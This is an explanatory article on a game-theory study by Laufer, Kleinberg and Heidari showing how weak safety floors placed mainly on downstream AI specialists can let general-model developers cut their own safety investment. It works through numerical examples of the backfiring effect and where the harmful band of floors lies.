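# When weak AI safety rules make products less safe: the Cornell and Carnegie Mellon model

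## The study and the question it asks

Many AI products come from at least two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, and another adapts it for a single use and sells the result. A government that wants safer products therefore has to decide which company its rules should apply to. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied that decision with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They call the first company the generalist and the second the specialist.

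The researchers' best-known finding concerns a law that sets a minimum safety level, or safety floor, for the specialist's finished product and demands little or nothing of the generalist. Such a law can make the product less safe if the floor is weak, meaning at or below the safety level the two companies would have reached on their own. The generalist knows that the law will make the specialist fill any gap in safety, so it can save money by leaving a bigger one.

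This claim is narrower than the headline of Yildirim's article on the technology site Gizmodo, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026). In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a floor on the generalist alone never backfires, however low it is. The very lowest floors on the specialist change nothing in their main worked example, because both companies already meet them. Floors do harm when they are somewhat higher than that but still weak, and apply wholly or mainly to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable floors on both companies can raise safety and leave both with higher profits than they would earn without any rule.

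### From general model to finished product

In an opinion piece for Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' clinical notes. The company would probably start from a large developer's general-purpose model and adapt it to the clinic. Both firms can improve safety, but in different ways.

The generalist decides how to train the model, how to test it on many kinds of task, which safeguards to build in, and how fully to document its behaviour for the companies that use it. The specialist decides how to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples from the specialist's field) and how to check its output against clinical standards. The specialist also decides whether a person reviews the summaries and how to watch for errors once doctors use the software.

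A generalist cannot foresee every clinical use, and a specialist cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If the software leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, the medical company is the one that knows how dangerous the omission is. But if this happened because the model tends to lose details in long documents, the generalist is far better placed to find and repair the problem, and the repair would also help the law firm and the bank that use the same model.

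Laufer and colleagues compare the generalist's model to a base camp on a mountain. Specialists in healthcare, law and finance all start from it and climb as far as their own costs and customers make worthwhile. The higher the camp, the less each of them has to climb.

Adaptation of this kind is common, at least among models that anyone can download. On his website, Laufer describes a separate study, with Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They traced which models were fine-tuned from which others and found sprawling "family trees". The study is weaker evidence about companies that pay for access to a closed model, as the maker of the clinical software might.

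### Which firm should a rule bind?

The case for regulating the specialist is that it knows how the product will be used. It is also among the last to change the product before it reaches the public. An early version of the paper, which Laufer and colleagues released in March 2025, contrasts a chatbot in a medical screening tool with similar technology in a grammar checker. Many of the worries about the first do not arise for the second, and a uniform rule on the underlying model would not easily distinguish them. Other scholars also favour rules about uses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) draws on the history of technology law to recommend that regulation target use cases and impact, and that lawmakers use technical thresholds only sparingly. But it also recommends that regulation cover the entire chain of risk behind a use, so rules about uses need not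 apply to specialists alone.

The argument for regulating the generalist is that its decisions carry over into every later product, and some faults, such as toxic or stereotyped output, can surface in almost any of them. If the generalist fixes such a fault once, many specialists may not have to. Generalists also tend to be the largest firms, with the most influence over where the technology goes, and a law that applies only to thousands of small application companies may not cover them.

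In the March version, Laufer and colleagues describe familiar weaknesses in both positions. Regulating only generalists risks giving a "free pass" to specialists who hope to make money from dangerous uses, while regulating only specialists may burden the "little guy" and slow the spread of useful products. Others would regulate neither, because they think the concerns are overblown compared with the economic benefits. Lawmakers have had to take a position on whom to regulate, and Colorado's AI Act, California's unsuccessful Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act each distinguish between developers of base models and companies further downstream.

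These arguments mostly leave out that a rule on one company can change what the other does. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. Suppliers may then relax their own quality controls because they expect every restaurant to do a final inspection. The comparison explains the worry but doesn't establish whether it is justified, since a restaurant can change suppliers, and a supplier with a reputation for bad meat will lose customers regardless of the law. Working out whether a generalist would gain by doing less requires a model of what safety costs each firm, what it adds to sales, and how the specialist would respond.

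### The game theory in plain words

A game in this sense consists of players, the choices open to each, the order in which they choose, and what each earns from every combination of choices. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the regulator first announces the floors. The generalist then invests in the technology, and the specialist sees the result before making its own investment. The regulator has no profits to pursue, so the two companies are the only real players.

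A made-up example can show how to solve such a game. Suppose the two companies equally split the revenue from a product, which currently earns $10 million. Either company can add a thorough round of safety tests for $6 million. Each round raises revenue by $10 million because buyers trust the product more. The generalist decides first.

| Who adds tests | Revenue ($ million) | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
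|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Generalist only | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Specialist only | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 30 | 9 | 9 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other player does. The specialist's best response is to skip its own tests whether or not the generalist has added tests. If the generalist has added them, the specialist earns 10 by skipping and 9 by adding its own. If the generalist has not, the specialist earns 5 by skipping and 4 by adding.

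*Backward induction* means solving the game from the last move to the first. The generalist can work out that the specialist will skip its tests even if the generalist runs its own. The generalist would end up with $4 million if it tested and $5 million if it skipped, so it skips too. Each company ends up with $5 million, although each would have had $9 million if both had tested. This happens because a round of tests is worth $10 million to the pair, but the company that pays $6 million for it gets only half of that gain.

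Talking beforehand would not help them. The specialist might promise to add tests if the generalist does, and a generalist who believed this would be willing to go first. But once the generalist has spent its money, the specialist does better by breaking the promise. Game theorists rule out promises and threats that a player would not carry out by looking for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a set of plans that no player could improve on by changing only its own plan. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point onward. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the plans are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Laufer and colleagues look for these equilibria, first without floors and then with them, and compare the safety of the product in each case.

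*Free riding* is spending less because another party will make up the difference. The textbook case involves a large group. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's payment will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can enjoy it without paying. Pollution is a standard example. The reasoning is a little different with only two companies, because each contribution clearly affects the product. A company that cuts its spending can count on the other to make up the difference only if something forces the other to.

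A law could require the specialist in the table to add tests. The generalist would then earn 10 by skipping its own tests and 9 by adding them, so it would leave all the testing to the specialist. The product would still be safer than before, because neither company was testing without the law. A law can backfire only if the companies would have invested in safety without it, because only then does the generalist have voluntary effort to withdraw. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about their model, noting that no rule can lower safety where the unregulated level is already zero.

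### From preprint to journal

The study grew out of *Fine-Tuning Games*, an earlier project that the same three researchers presented at the Web Conference in 2024. In that model, a generalist and a specialist bargained over revenue and then invested in performance. There was no regulator and no separate measure of safety. Laufer summarises the result as showing that a specialist field might abstain, contribute or free ride, depending on its costs. The later paper added the legal floors and made safety a second quality of the product.

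Laufer and colleagues posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025. They proved their theorems for a simplified game in which safety was the product's only quality, and relied on numerical examples for the game with both safety and performance. Bargaining between the two companies over their shares of the revenue was a fixed step in the game. In the June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues proved that backfiring occurs in a broad class of games with both qualities. They also treated the revenue share as a given number, and added bargaining separately to test whether the effect survives. The March abstract attributed the danger to weak rules "only" on specialists. The June abstract changed this to "predominantly", which fits the revised paper's statement that backfiring can occur when both companies face a floor.

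Laufer presented the work in Pittsburgh in November 2025 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, also lists *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, with the June abstract. Laufer's curriculum vitae (2026), dated January, lists the paper as under revision at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The journal published it on 20 July 2026, according to Yildirim's report the next day.

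Laufer did the research as a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, and Microsoft now lists him as a senior applied scientist. Kleinberg, one of Laufer's two doctoral advisers, is a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell. Heidari holds a post in ethics and computational technologies at Carnegie Mellon. A MacArthur Foundation grant supported the work, and the authors had further funding from public agencies, foundations and companies.

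### What kind of evidence a model provides

Laufer and colleagues chose a formal model because trying out every possible arrangement of rules and measuring the results would be prohibitive. They specify what the companies want, what investment costs them and what the law requires, and then derive what the companies would do. They did not observe any company cutting its safety budget.

If the proofs are right, backfiring must occur wherever the assumptions hold, which no survey or experiment could establish with the same certainty. But the proofs do not show how often the assumptions hold, and neither do the paper's simulations. One simulation solves the game for 105,651 pairs of floors, but every result is calculated from the same assumptions.

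The model is also sparse, with a single number representing everything that might count as safety, from biased output to physical injury. The theorems prove that some harmful floors exist, but Laufer and his coauthors leave the general size of the effect to later research. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law and cannot determine whether policymakers should use audits, liability, taxes or some other instrument.

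The result is still informative, because one sound counterexample is enough to show that a low minimum standard can make a product less safe. Before it, someone could reasonably have believed that such a standard is at worst useless, since a minimum below the product's present safety level seems to require nothing new of anyone. Showing that the counterexample resembles a real market takes more. Anyone who wants to apply or reject the result has to check which of its assumptions fit the market in question. Competition is an obvious one to check, since the proofs cover one generalist and one specialist, and the authors say they do not know how rivalry between several firms would change the outcome.

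## How the model works

The turn-taking, shared revenue and rising costs in this game come from *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which modeled performance alone. Adding safety as a second quality lets a regulator push the product in a direction other than the most profitable one.

Removing performance and the floors turns the new game into the old one, with safety in place of performance. This reduced version can be solved by hand. The two companies already conflict in it, and the later results depend on that conflict.

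### The order of play

The technology starts at zero in both performance and safety. The game then has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a floor for each company, θG for the generalist and θD for the specialist (θ is the Greek letter theta). Either floor can be zero.
2. The generalist walks away or invests. If it invests, it brings the technology to performance level α₀ (alpha) and safety level β₀ (beta).
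3. The specialist sees those levels and walks away or carries on. If it carries on, it brings the product to performance level α₁ and safety level β₁.
4. The product earns revenue. The generalist receives a fraction δ (delta), its revenue share, and the specialist receives the rest.

Between steps 2 and 3, the specialist can raise either quality but cannot lower it. If either company walks away, both get a payoff of zero, even if the generalist has already invested. This is odd, because a real company would have lost the money it invested. It does not affect the solution, though, because a generalist that foresees the specialist leaving can always do at least as well by leaving first.

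In this model, safety means any investment that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Laufer and colleagues give as examples research into unsafe uses, filters in the product, and extra training that prevents hateful or dangerous output. Performance can mean general skills, such as reasoning and coding, or how well the product does a specific task, such as summarizing medical notes. The mathematics would be the same for any other two qualities that customers pay for, if the law set a minimum for one of them.

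The revenue share works like the commission in an app store. *Fine-Tuning Games* gives the example of Apple, which lets other companies write software for the iPhone and takes part of what customers spend on it. In the paper's own illustration, a generalist and a specialist agree to split revenue 80 to 20. The generalist brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. The product earns 25, of which the generalist gets 20 and the specialist gets 5.

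Even a generalist that can dictate the split may prefer to give the specialist some of the revenue, because a specialist that receives nothing has no reason to improve the product. Under the cost formulas below, a generalist whose costs are twice the specialist's does best with two thirds of the revenue. If their costs are equal, the generalist does best by keeping all of it. The newer paper's main example sets δ at 0.5.

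### What each company earns

Each company tries to maximise its profit, which the papers call its utility: its part of the revenue minus the cost of its own work. In the March 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues write the profits for the safety-only game as follows:

Generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
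| β₀ | Safety level when the generalist has finished | The generalist chooses it |
| β₁ | Safety level of the finished product | The specialist chooses it |
| r | Revenue that each unit of final safety brings in | 1 |
| δ | Generalist's share of the revenue | 0.5 |
| c₀ | How expensive safety work is for the generalist | 1 |
| c₁ | How expensive safety work is for the specialist | 1 |

Both companies' revenue depends on β₁, because customers pay for the finished product, not for each company's contribution. Each company's cost depends only on how much it adds. The generalist starts from zero and adds β₀, while the specialist adds β₁ − β₀, the difference between the level it delivers and the level it received. Both companies know all of these numbers, including each other's costs.

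Revenue rises in proportion to what a company adds, while cost rises with the square of it, so doubling an addition doubles its revenue but quadruples its cost. For example, raising safety from 0 to 0.1 costs the generalist 0.01, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 costs 0.09 (0.5² − 0.4²). Each step adds 0.1 to revenue, and the generalist gets half of that, 0.05, so only the first step is profitable.

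The squares mean that improvement gets harder as it goes on. A company can fix obvious faults cheaply but has to search much longer for rare ones. The squares also keep the problem solvable. If costs rose in a straight line, as the benefits do, a company would either invest nothing or want to keep investing without limit, depending on which line was steeper.

The specialist pays only for what it adds, so its first additions cost little however much the generalist has already done. Two companies that add 0.25 each spend 0.0625 each, or 0.125 together, while a single company that adds the whole 0.5 spends 0.25. Dividing the work therefore costs less in the model, even when the companies have identical skills.

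### Solving the game without floors

Backward induction starts with the specialist, who moves last. Whatever safety level it receives, it collects half the revenue from that level without doing anything further. Its only decision is how much to add, and here is what different additions are worth to it:

| Specialist's addition | Extra revenue it receives | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
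| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The best addition is 0.25. If the specialist adds x, the gain is 0.5x − x², which is highest where 0.5 − 2x equals zero. The generalist's level β₀ does not appear in this calculation, so the specialist adds 0.25 whether it receives a very safe model or a very unsafe one.

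The generalist can work this out in advance. Final safety will be its own safety level, β₀, plus 0.25, so its profit will be 0.5(β₀ + 0.25) − β₀². This is highest when β₀ is also 0.25. The finished product's safety level and revenue are then both 0.5. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

For other values of the symbols, the generalist invests δr/(2c₀) and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). Each company does more if it gets a larger share of the revenue or its work becomes cheaper. Moving first gives the generalist no advantage here, because neither company's best addition depends on the other's. Their choices would not change if they moved at the same time.

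Neither company drops out, because a company that does nothing has no costs and still earns some revenue. Both also do some of the work. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so the first tiny improvement costs almost nothing, and any company with a share of the revenue will make it. *Fine-Tuning Games* also covers specialists whose first improvement would cost more than it earned them. Such a specialist sells the generalist's model unchanged, and Laufer and colleagues call it a free-rider.

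When the generalist and the specialist face the same costs, the split of revenue doesn't affect the final safety level. If the generalist receives 80 per cent, it invests 0.4 and the specialist adds only 0.1, so the product again reaches 0.5. But the uneven split raises their total spending. The generalist spends 0.16 and the specialist 0.01, which leaves a combined profit of 0.33, compared with 0.375 under an equal split.

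### Why both companies could do better

Suppose the two companies merged but each team kept its own costs. The merged company's profit would be all the revenue minus both teams' costs, so it would have each team continue until the last bit of work cost as much as it earned. Each team would then add 0.5 to safety, bringing it to 1, twice the level in the unregulated outcome. Revenue would be 1 and costs 0.5, leaving a profit of 0.5, or 0.25 for each team. That is a third more than the 0.1875 each company makes on its own.

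The separate companies stop earlier because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. For example, a generalist that has reached 0.25 would spend 0.0051 to add another 0.01. The extra work would bring in 0.01 of revenue, so the pair would gain. But the generalist's half is 0.005, slightly less than the cost, so it stops. The specialist would have received the other 0.005 without doing any work, but the generalist has no reason to count that.

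The combinations of the two amounts form the same pattern as the made-up example with two rounds of safety tests:

| Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies prefer the last row to the first. But either could raise its profit from 0.25 in the last row to 0.3125 by cutting its addition back to 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

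A different revenue share cannot solve the problem, because a larger share for one company means a smaller share for the other. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer and colleagues calculate the share that maximises combined profit. The generalist's share is c₁/(c₀ + c₁), so it would get 75 per cent if the specialist's costs were three times its own. They call this the "vertical monopoly" solution, after a single owner who controls both companies. However, this owner sets only the split, and each company still chooses its investment to maximise its own profit. With equal costs, the best split is half and half, which yields the combined profit of 0.375 from the example, compared with the 0.5 that a real merger could achieve.

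With more customers, the generalist would invest more, but safety would still fall short of the level that maximises the companies' combined profit. A generalist pays for its model once and collects revenue from every specialist who adapts it. With two specialists identical to the one in the example, it would invest 0.5 instead of 0.25, and each finished product would reach 0.75. The level that maximises the three companies' combined profit would also rise, to 1.5, so safety would still be half that level.

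All of these are optimums for the companies alone. The profit formulas count the harm an unsafe product might do only to the extent that customers pay more for safety, and they leave out any benefit customers get beyond the price they pay. *Fine-Tuning Games* notes that a measure of what is best for society would have to include consumers and outsiders as well as the two producers, and that combining all these interests in one function would be ambitious.

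### Adding performance

In the full game, each company chooses how much to add to performance and to safety at the same time. Revenue is still a straight line, rαα₁ + rββ₁, where rα and rβ are what a unit of each quality brings in. The cost now has three parts. If a company adds an amount a to performance and b to safety, it pays:

Cost = cααa² + 2cαβab + cββb²

The first and last terms are the squared costs. The middle term is the cost interaction, which makes doing the two pieces of work together more or less expensive than doing them separately. Laufer and colleagues store the coefficients in a *cost matrix*, a two-by-two grid with cαα and cββ on the diagonal and cαβ in the other two cells. Each company has its own matrix, C₀ for the generalist and C₁ for the specialist.

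If cαβ is zero, the qualities are *separable*, and work on one has no effect on the cost of the other. If it is negative, they are *complementary*. For example, a company might clean up its training data and get a model that is both more accurate and less toxic. If cαβ is positive, the qualities *interfere*. A filter against dangerous answers might also block useful ones, and engineers would then have to spend time repairing the damage. The model requires cαβ to stay above −√(cααcββ), since otherwise some mixture of work would have a negative cost.

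The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to two companies with identical matrices. Every other coefficient is 1, the revenue share is 0.5, and there are no floors.

| Cost interaction cαβ | Cost of adding 0.25 to both qualities | What each company adds to each quality | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complementary) | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 (separable) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
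| 0.5 (interfering) | 0.1875 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The middle row is the main worked example in the newer paper. Its safety figures are the same as in the safety-only game because, without a cost interaction, the safety and performance decisions do not affect each other. Each company earns a profit of 0.1875 from safety and 0.1875 from performance, for a total of 0.375.

In matrix notation, the generalist invests (δ/2)C₀⁻¹r and the specialist adds ((1 − δ)/2)C₁⁻¹r. Here r is the pair of revenue figures, and multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the cost matrix, replaces dividing by c₀ or c₁. The formulas hold as long as the companies want to work on both qualities. If the interference is too strong, each company will put all its effort into one of them. Laufer and colleagues find the best plan in every case by listing four candidates for each company (improve both qualities, only safety, only performance,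 or neither) and checking which is possible and earns the most.

The cost interaction applies only within a company. A specialist's safety work may become more expensive because of its own performance work, but not because of the generalist's. As in the simpler game, the specialist's costs depend only on what it adds.

### How a floor enters

Under a floor, the generalist may choose only values of β₀ that are at least θG, and the specialist only values of β₁ that are at least θD. The equations contain no fine that a company could choose to pay, although Laufer and colleagues speak of penalties for missing the floor. The model works as if the penalty were so large that no company would risk it, so each company must comply or leave the market.

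The two floors can describe several kinds of law, none of which sets a minimum for performance. A rule on the specialist alone has θG at zero and θD above zero. For a rule on the generalist alone, the paper sets θG and θD equal, because the specialist cannot lower the safety level it receives and the finished product therefore automatically meets the same minimum. A rule on both companies has a positive θG and a higher θD.

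The simplest case is a floor on the generalist. In the safety-only example, a floor of 0.2 has no effect because the generalist already invests 0.25. A floor of 0.3 makes it invest exactly 0.3, since investing more would lower its profit further. The specialist still adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.55. The generalist's profit falls slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.185, while the specialist's rises to 0.2125 because it receives a safer model without investing more.

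If the qualities interact, a safety floor also affects performance. In the interfering example from the table, the generalist would choose 0.167 for each quality without a floor. A safety floor of 0.3 makes performance work more expensive, so the generalist cuts performance to 0.1. In the complementary example, the generalist would choose 0.5 for both. A safety floor of 0.6 makes performance work cheaper, so the generalist raises performance to 0.55.

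In the safety-only game, the specialist delivers either the floor or the safety level it would have chosen without one, whichever is higher. If that would mean a loss, it leaves the market. Suppose the floor is 1 and the generalist hands over a model with a safety level of 0.25. The specialist would have to spend 0.5625 to add the remaining 0.75, but its half of the revenue would be only 0.5, so it leaves and both companies get nothing. To sell anything under such a floor, the generalist has to deliver enough safety to keep the specialist in the market.

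With a floor on the finished product, the specialist's addition can depend on how much the generalist has done, instead of always being 0.25. The generalist knows this when it chooses its investment.

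## What "weak" and "backfiring" mean, and how the effect arises

A floor on the finished product's safety lets the generalist leave safety work to the specialist. Whether this makes the product less safe depends on how the floor compares with the safety level the two companies would have reached without it.

### Two definitions

Laufer and colleagues call a rule *weak* if its floor is at or below the safety level the product would have without regulation. That level is 0.5 in the safety-only example, so a floor of 0.4 on the specialist is weak and a floor of 0.6 is not.

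A rule *backfires* if the finished product is less safe than it would have been without regulation. In symbols, a floor θ backfires if β₁(θ) < β₁(0), where β₁(θ) is the final safety level after both companies choose their most profitable responses to the floor.

Comparing two numbers shows whether a rule is weak, but finding out whether it backfires requires solving the game. Every rule that backfires is weak, because a product on sale must meet its floor, so a floor of 0.5 or more cannot leave the product below 0.5. But many weak rules do not backfire. In the example, a floor of 0.3 is weak and changes nothing.

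Neither definition depends on whether a floor looks demanding. For example, three markets, each with its own generalist and specialist, might differ only in how much customers pay for safety. As before, the companies split revenue equally and have the same costs. The floor on the specialist is 0.4 in all three markets.

| Revenue per unit of safety (r) | Safety without a rule | Safety with a floor of 0.4 |
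|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The floor makes the product safer in the market where customers pay least for safety, because it requires more than the companies would have done otherwise. It is too low to affect anyone's decision in the market where customers pay most. In the market between them, it makes the product less safe.

The March 2025 version of the paper has a similar illustration, with one generalist, specialists in three fields, and a floor of 1.2 on all the specialists. That floor backfires in two of the three fields. In the published article's version of the illustration, a single floor backfires in all three.

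A floor can also become weak without any change to the law. In the safety-only example, a floor of 0.8 is a strong rule, because it raises safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Now suppose better tools halve the cost of safety work for both companies. Without a rule, they would reach a safety level of 1. With the rule, the generalist does best by investing nothing, and the specialist brings the product to 0.8. An inspector would see no decline, because the product is as safe as it was before the tools improved, but it is a fifth less safe than it would be without the law.

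This makes weakness hard to detect. A regulator can measure how safe a product is under the current law, but has to estimate how safe it would have been without that law.

### How a floor that the companies already meet can lower safety

In the safety-only example, the specialist faces a floor of 0.4 and the generalist faces none. Without the floor, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The companies could do the same under the floor and still comply with the law, so it seems to require nothing of them.

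The specialist adds its usual 0.25 if that is enough to reach 0.4. Otherwise it adds just enough to reach 0.4, which Laufer and colleagues call *minimal compliance*.

The generalist can therefore predict what will happen after each choice it might make:

| Generalist's investment | Specialist's addition | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
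| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.1975 | 0.0775 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1775 | 0.1375 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1775 | 0.2375 |

If the generalist invests between 0 and 0.15, its work has no effect on the finished product, because the specialist will bring the product to 0.4 anyway. The generalist would be spending money only to save the specialist some work. Above 0.15, each improvement the generalist makes reaches the customer. The generalist's profit rises until it has invested 0.25, as it would without a floor, and falls after that.

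The generalist's two best options are now to invest 0.25 and earn 0.1875, or to invest nothing and earn 0.2. It invests nothing, the specialist brings the product up to the floor, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any investment between 0 and 0.25 would earn less than 0.2, so the generalist's investment drops all at once rather than shrinking gradually as the floor rises.

In the unregulated game, the generalist would have earned less by investing nothing. The specialist would still have added its usual 0.25, so final safety would have been only 0.25. The generalist's half of the revenue would then have been 0.125, well below the 0.1875 it earned by contributing. It therefore had a reason to invest, because otherwise the product would have been less valuable. The floor weakens that reason, since the product will now reach a safety level of 0.4 even if the generalist does nothing.

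Laufer and colleagues explain the switch in terms of control. A generalist would like the specialist to do more safety work but cannot force it to. A law that binds the specialist can. The generalist can then free ride, cutting its own costs by leaving a safety gap that the specialist has to fill before either can sell anything.

The specialist is worse off, but it has no good way to resist. It might threaten to abandon the product unless the generalist does its usual share. But once the generalist has delivered a model with no safety work, the specialist can earn 0.04 by finishing the product and nothing by leaving. The generalist knows this and ignores the threat. Moving first helps the generalist here, though it didn't in the unregulated game, because the generalist decides how much work is left for the specialist.

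With the floor in place, the specialist adds 0.4 instead of 0.25, an increase of 0.15, but the generalist cuts its investment by 0.25. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer describes the same general pattern, in which the model maker can reduce its safety investment by more than the downstream company adds. An auditor who looked only at the specialist would see a company doing more in response to the law.

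The floor also raises the two companies' total spending on safety from 0.125 to 0.16, an increase of 28 per cent, yet the product is 20 per cent less safe. The money buys less safety because one company now does all the work instead of sharing it. When Laufer and colleagues write of lower "total investment in safety", they mean the safety level that the companies reach. Someone who measured spending instead would conclude that this floor had worked.

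Only the generalist gains. Its profit rises by 0.0125, or about 7 per cent, while the specialist's falls by 0.1475, or nearly 80 per cent.

### What happens as the floor rises

The next table shows the results of the same method for a range of floors on the specialist, still with no floor on the generalist. The generalist's investment and the two profits are rounded where necessary.

| Floor on the specialist | Generalist's investment | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
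|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 2 | Leaves | No product | 0 | 0 |

A floor of 0.3 changes nothing because it guarantees the generalist too little. If the generalist invested nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.3 and the generalist would earn 0.15, less than the 0.1875 it already earns.

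At 0.49 the product is only slightly less safe than in the unregulated outcome, but the specialist has lost almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues used this floor for their first proof that backfiring is possible. They also let the companies renegotiate their revenue shares, which changes the profits but leaves the product's safety at 0.49.

A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the generalist can no longer leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist's profit is half the revenue minus the square of the gap it has to fill. Under a floor of 0.6, half the revenue is 0.3, so the largest gap it can fill without a loss is √0.3, or about 0.548. The generalist has to supply the remaining 0.052, since otherwise the specialist would leave and neither company would earn anything. For a floor θ above 0.5, the generalist in this example invests θ − √(0.5θ).

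It supplies no more than that, so the specialist's profit is zero in all these rows. The specialist is indifferent between staying and leaving, and stays by assumption. Laufer and colleagues note in the March version that rules on specialists alone often benefit the generalist, because they let it take the specialist's surplus. In this example, a floor of 1.125 gives the generalist its highest profit, about 0.42, which is more than twice its unregulated profit. A generalist in this position would have a financial reason to support a strict safety law for its customers.

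Under a floor of 0.6, the generalist still free rides, investing about a fifth of what it would without the rule. But the product is safer, so the rule does not backfire. Free riding makes the product less safe only when the law requires the specialist to reach a lower safety level than the two companies would have reached together. Once the floor is above about 0.93, the generalist has to invest more than it would without the rule.

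As the floor approaches 2, this requirement uses up the generalist's profit too. At exactly 2, each company adds 1, spends 1 and receives 1 in revenue. Above 2, at least one company would lose money however they divided the work, so both leave the market.

Adding performance to the model changes the companies' profits and the floor at which they leave the market, but not the floor at which the generalist stops its safety work. In the main worked example by Laufer and colleagues, each company also earns 0.1875 from performance. The specialist can use that money to pay for compliance, so it can do all the safety work under any floor up to 0.75, instead of 0.5. Under a floor of 0.6, the generalist invests nothing in safety and the specialist still makes a profit of 0.1275. According to the paper's formulas, the companies leave the market when the floor passes about 2.37.

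### Where the harmful band begins and ends

In the safety-only example, the generalist switches plans somewhere between a floor of 0.3 and a floor of 0.4. The exact point comes from comparing its two profits. If it continues as before, it earns half of 0.5 minus the cost of its work:

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

If it invests nothing, it has no costs and earns half of whatever the floor guarantees:

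0.5 × θ

The two are equal when θ is 0.375, so the generalist has no preference between the plans at that point. Below 0.375, it keeps investing. Above 0.375, it invests nothing, and the product is less safe than in the unregulated outcome until the floor reaches 0.5.

The same comparison works with letters instead of numbers. Let β₀ and β₁ stand for the generalist's investment and the final safety level in the unregulated outcome. By investing nothing, the generalist saves its whole safety cost, c₀β₀². It also loses its share of the revenue from the missing safety, δr(β₁ − θ). It gains overall if

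δr(β₁ − θ) < c₀β₀²

In the unregulated outcome the generalist invests δr/(2c₀), so its safety cost equals half of δrβ₀. Substituting this and dividing both sides by δr leaves a simple condition:

β₁ − θ < β₀/2

The harmful band runs from the unregulated safety level minus half the generalist's unregulated investment up to the unregulated safety level. In the example, that is from 0.375 (0.5 − 0.125) to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues express the same condition in their proof as a maximum shortfall of δr/(4c₀).

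The band is wider when the generalist would have invested more without regulation, because it then has more to withdraw. The specialist's contribution shifts the band without changing its width, as long as the specialist can afford to do all the work at the bottom of the band. It can if the generalist's unregulated investment is at most twice the specialist's. Otherwise, the generalist has to keep contributing a little even while it free rides, and the lower end of the band comes from a fourth-degree equation. Laufer and colleagues do not write out its solution, which they expect to be much clumsier than their other formulas.

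The following figures show the band for different revenue shares in the safety-only example. The product's unregulated safety level is 0.5 in every row.

| Generalist's revenue share | Generalist's unregulated investment | Harmful band | Largest possible loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 25 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.4 | 0.304 to 0.5 | 39 per cent |

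With 80 per cent of the revenue, the generalist would have done four times as much safety work as the specialist, so the last row requires the more complicated equation. In the March version, Laufer and colleagues also found a wider band and larger losses when the generalist gets more of the revenue.

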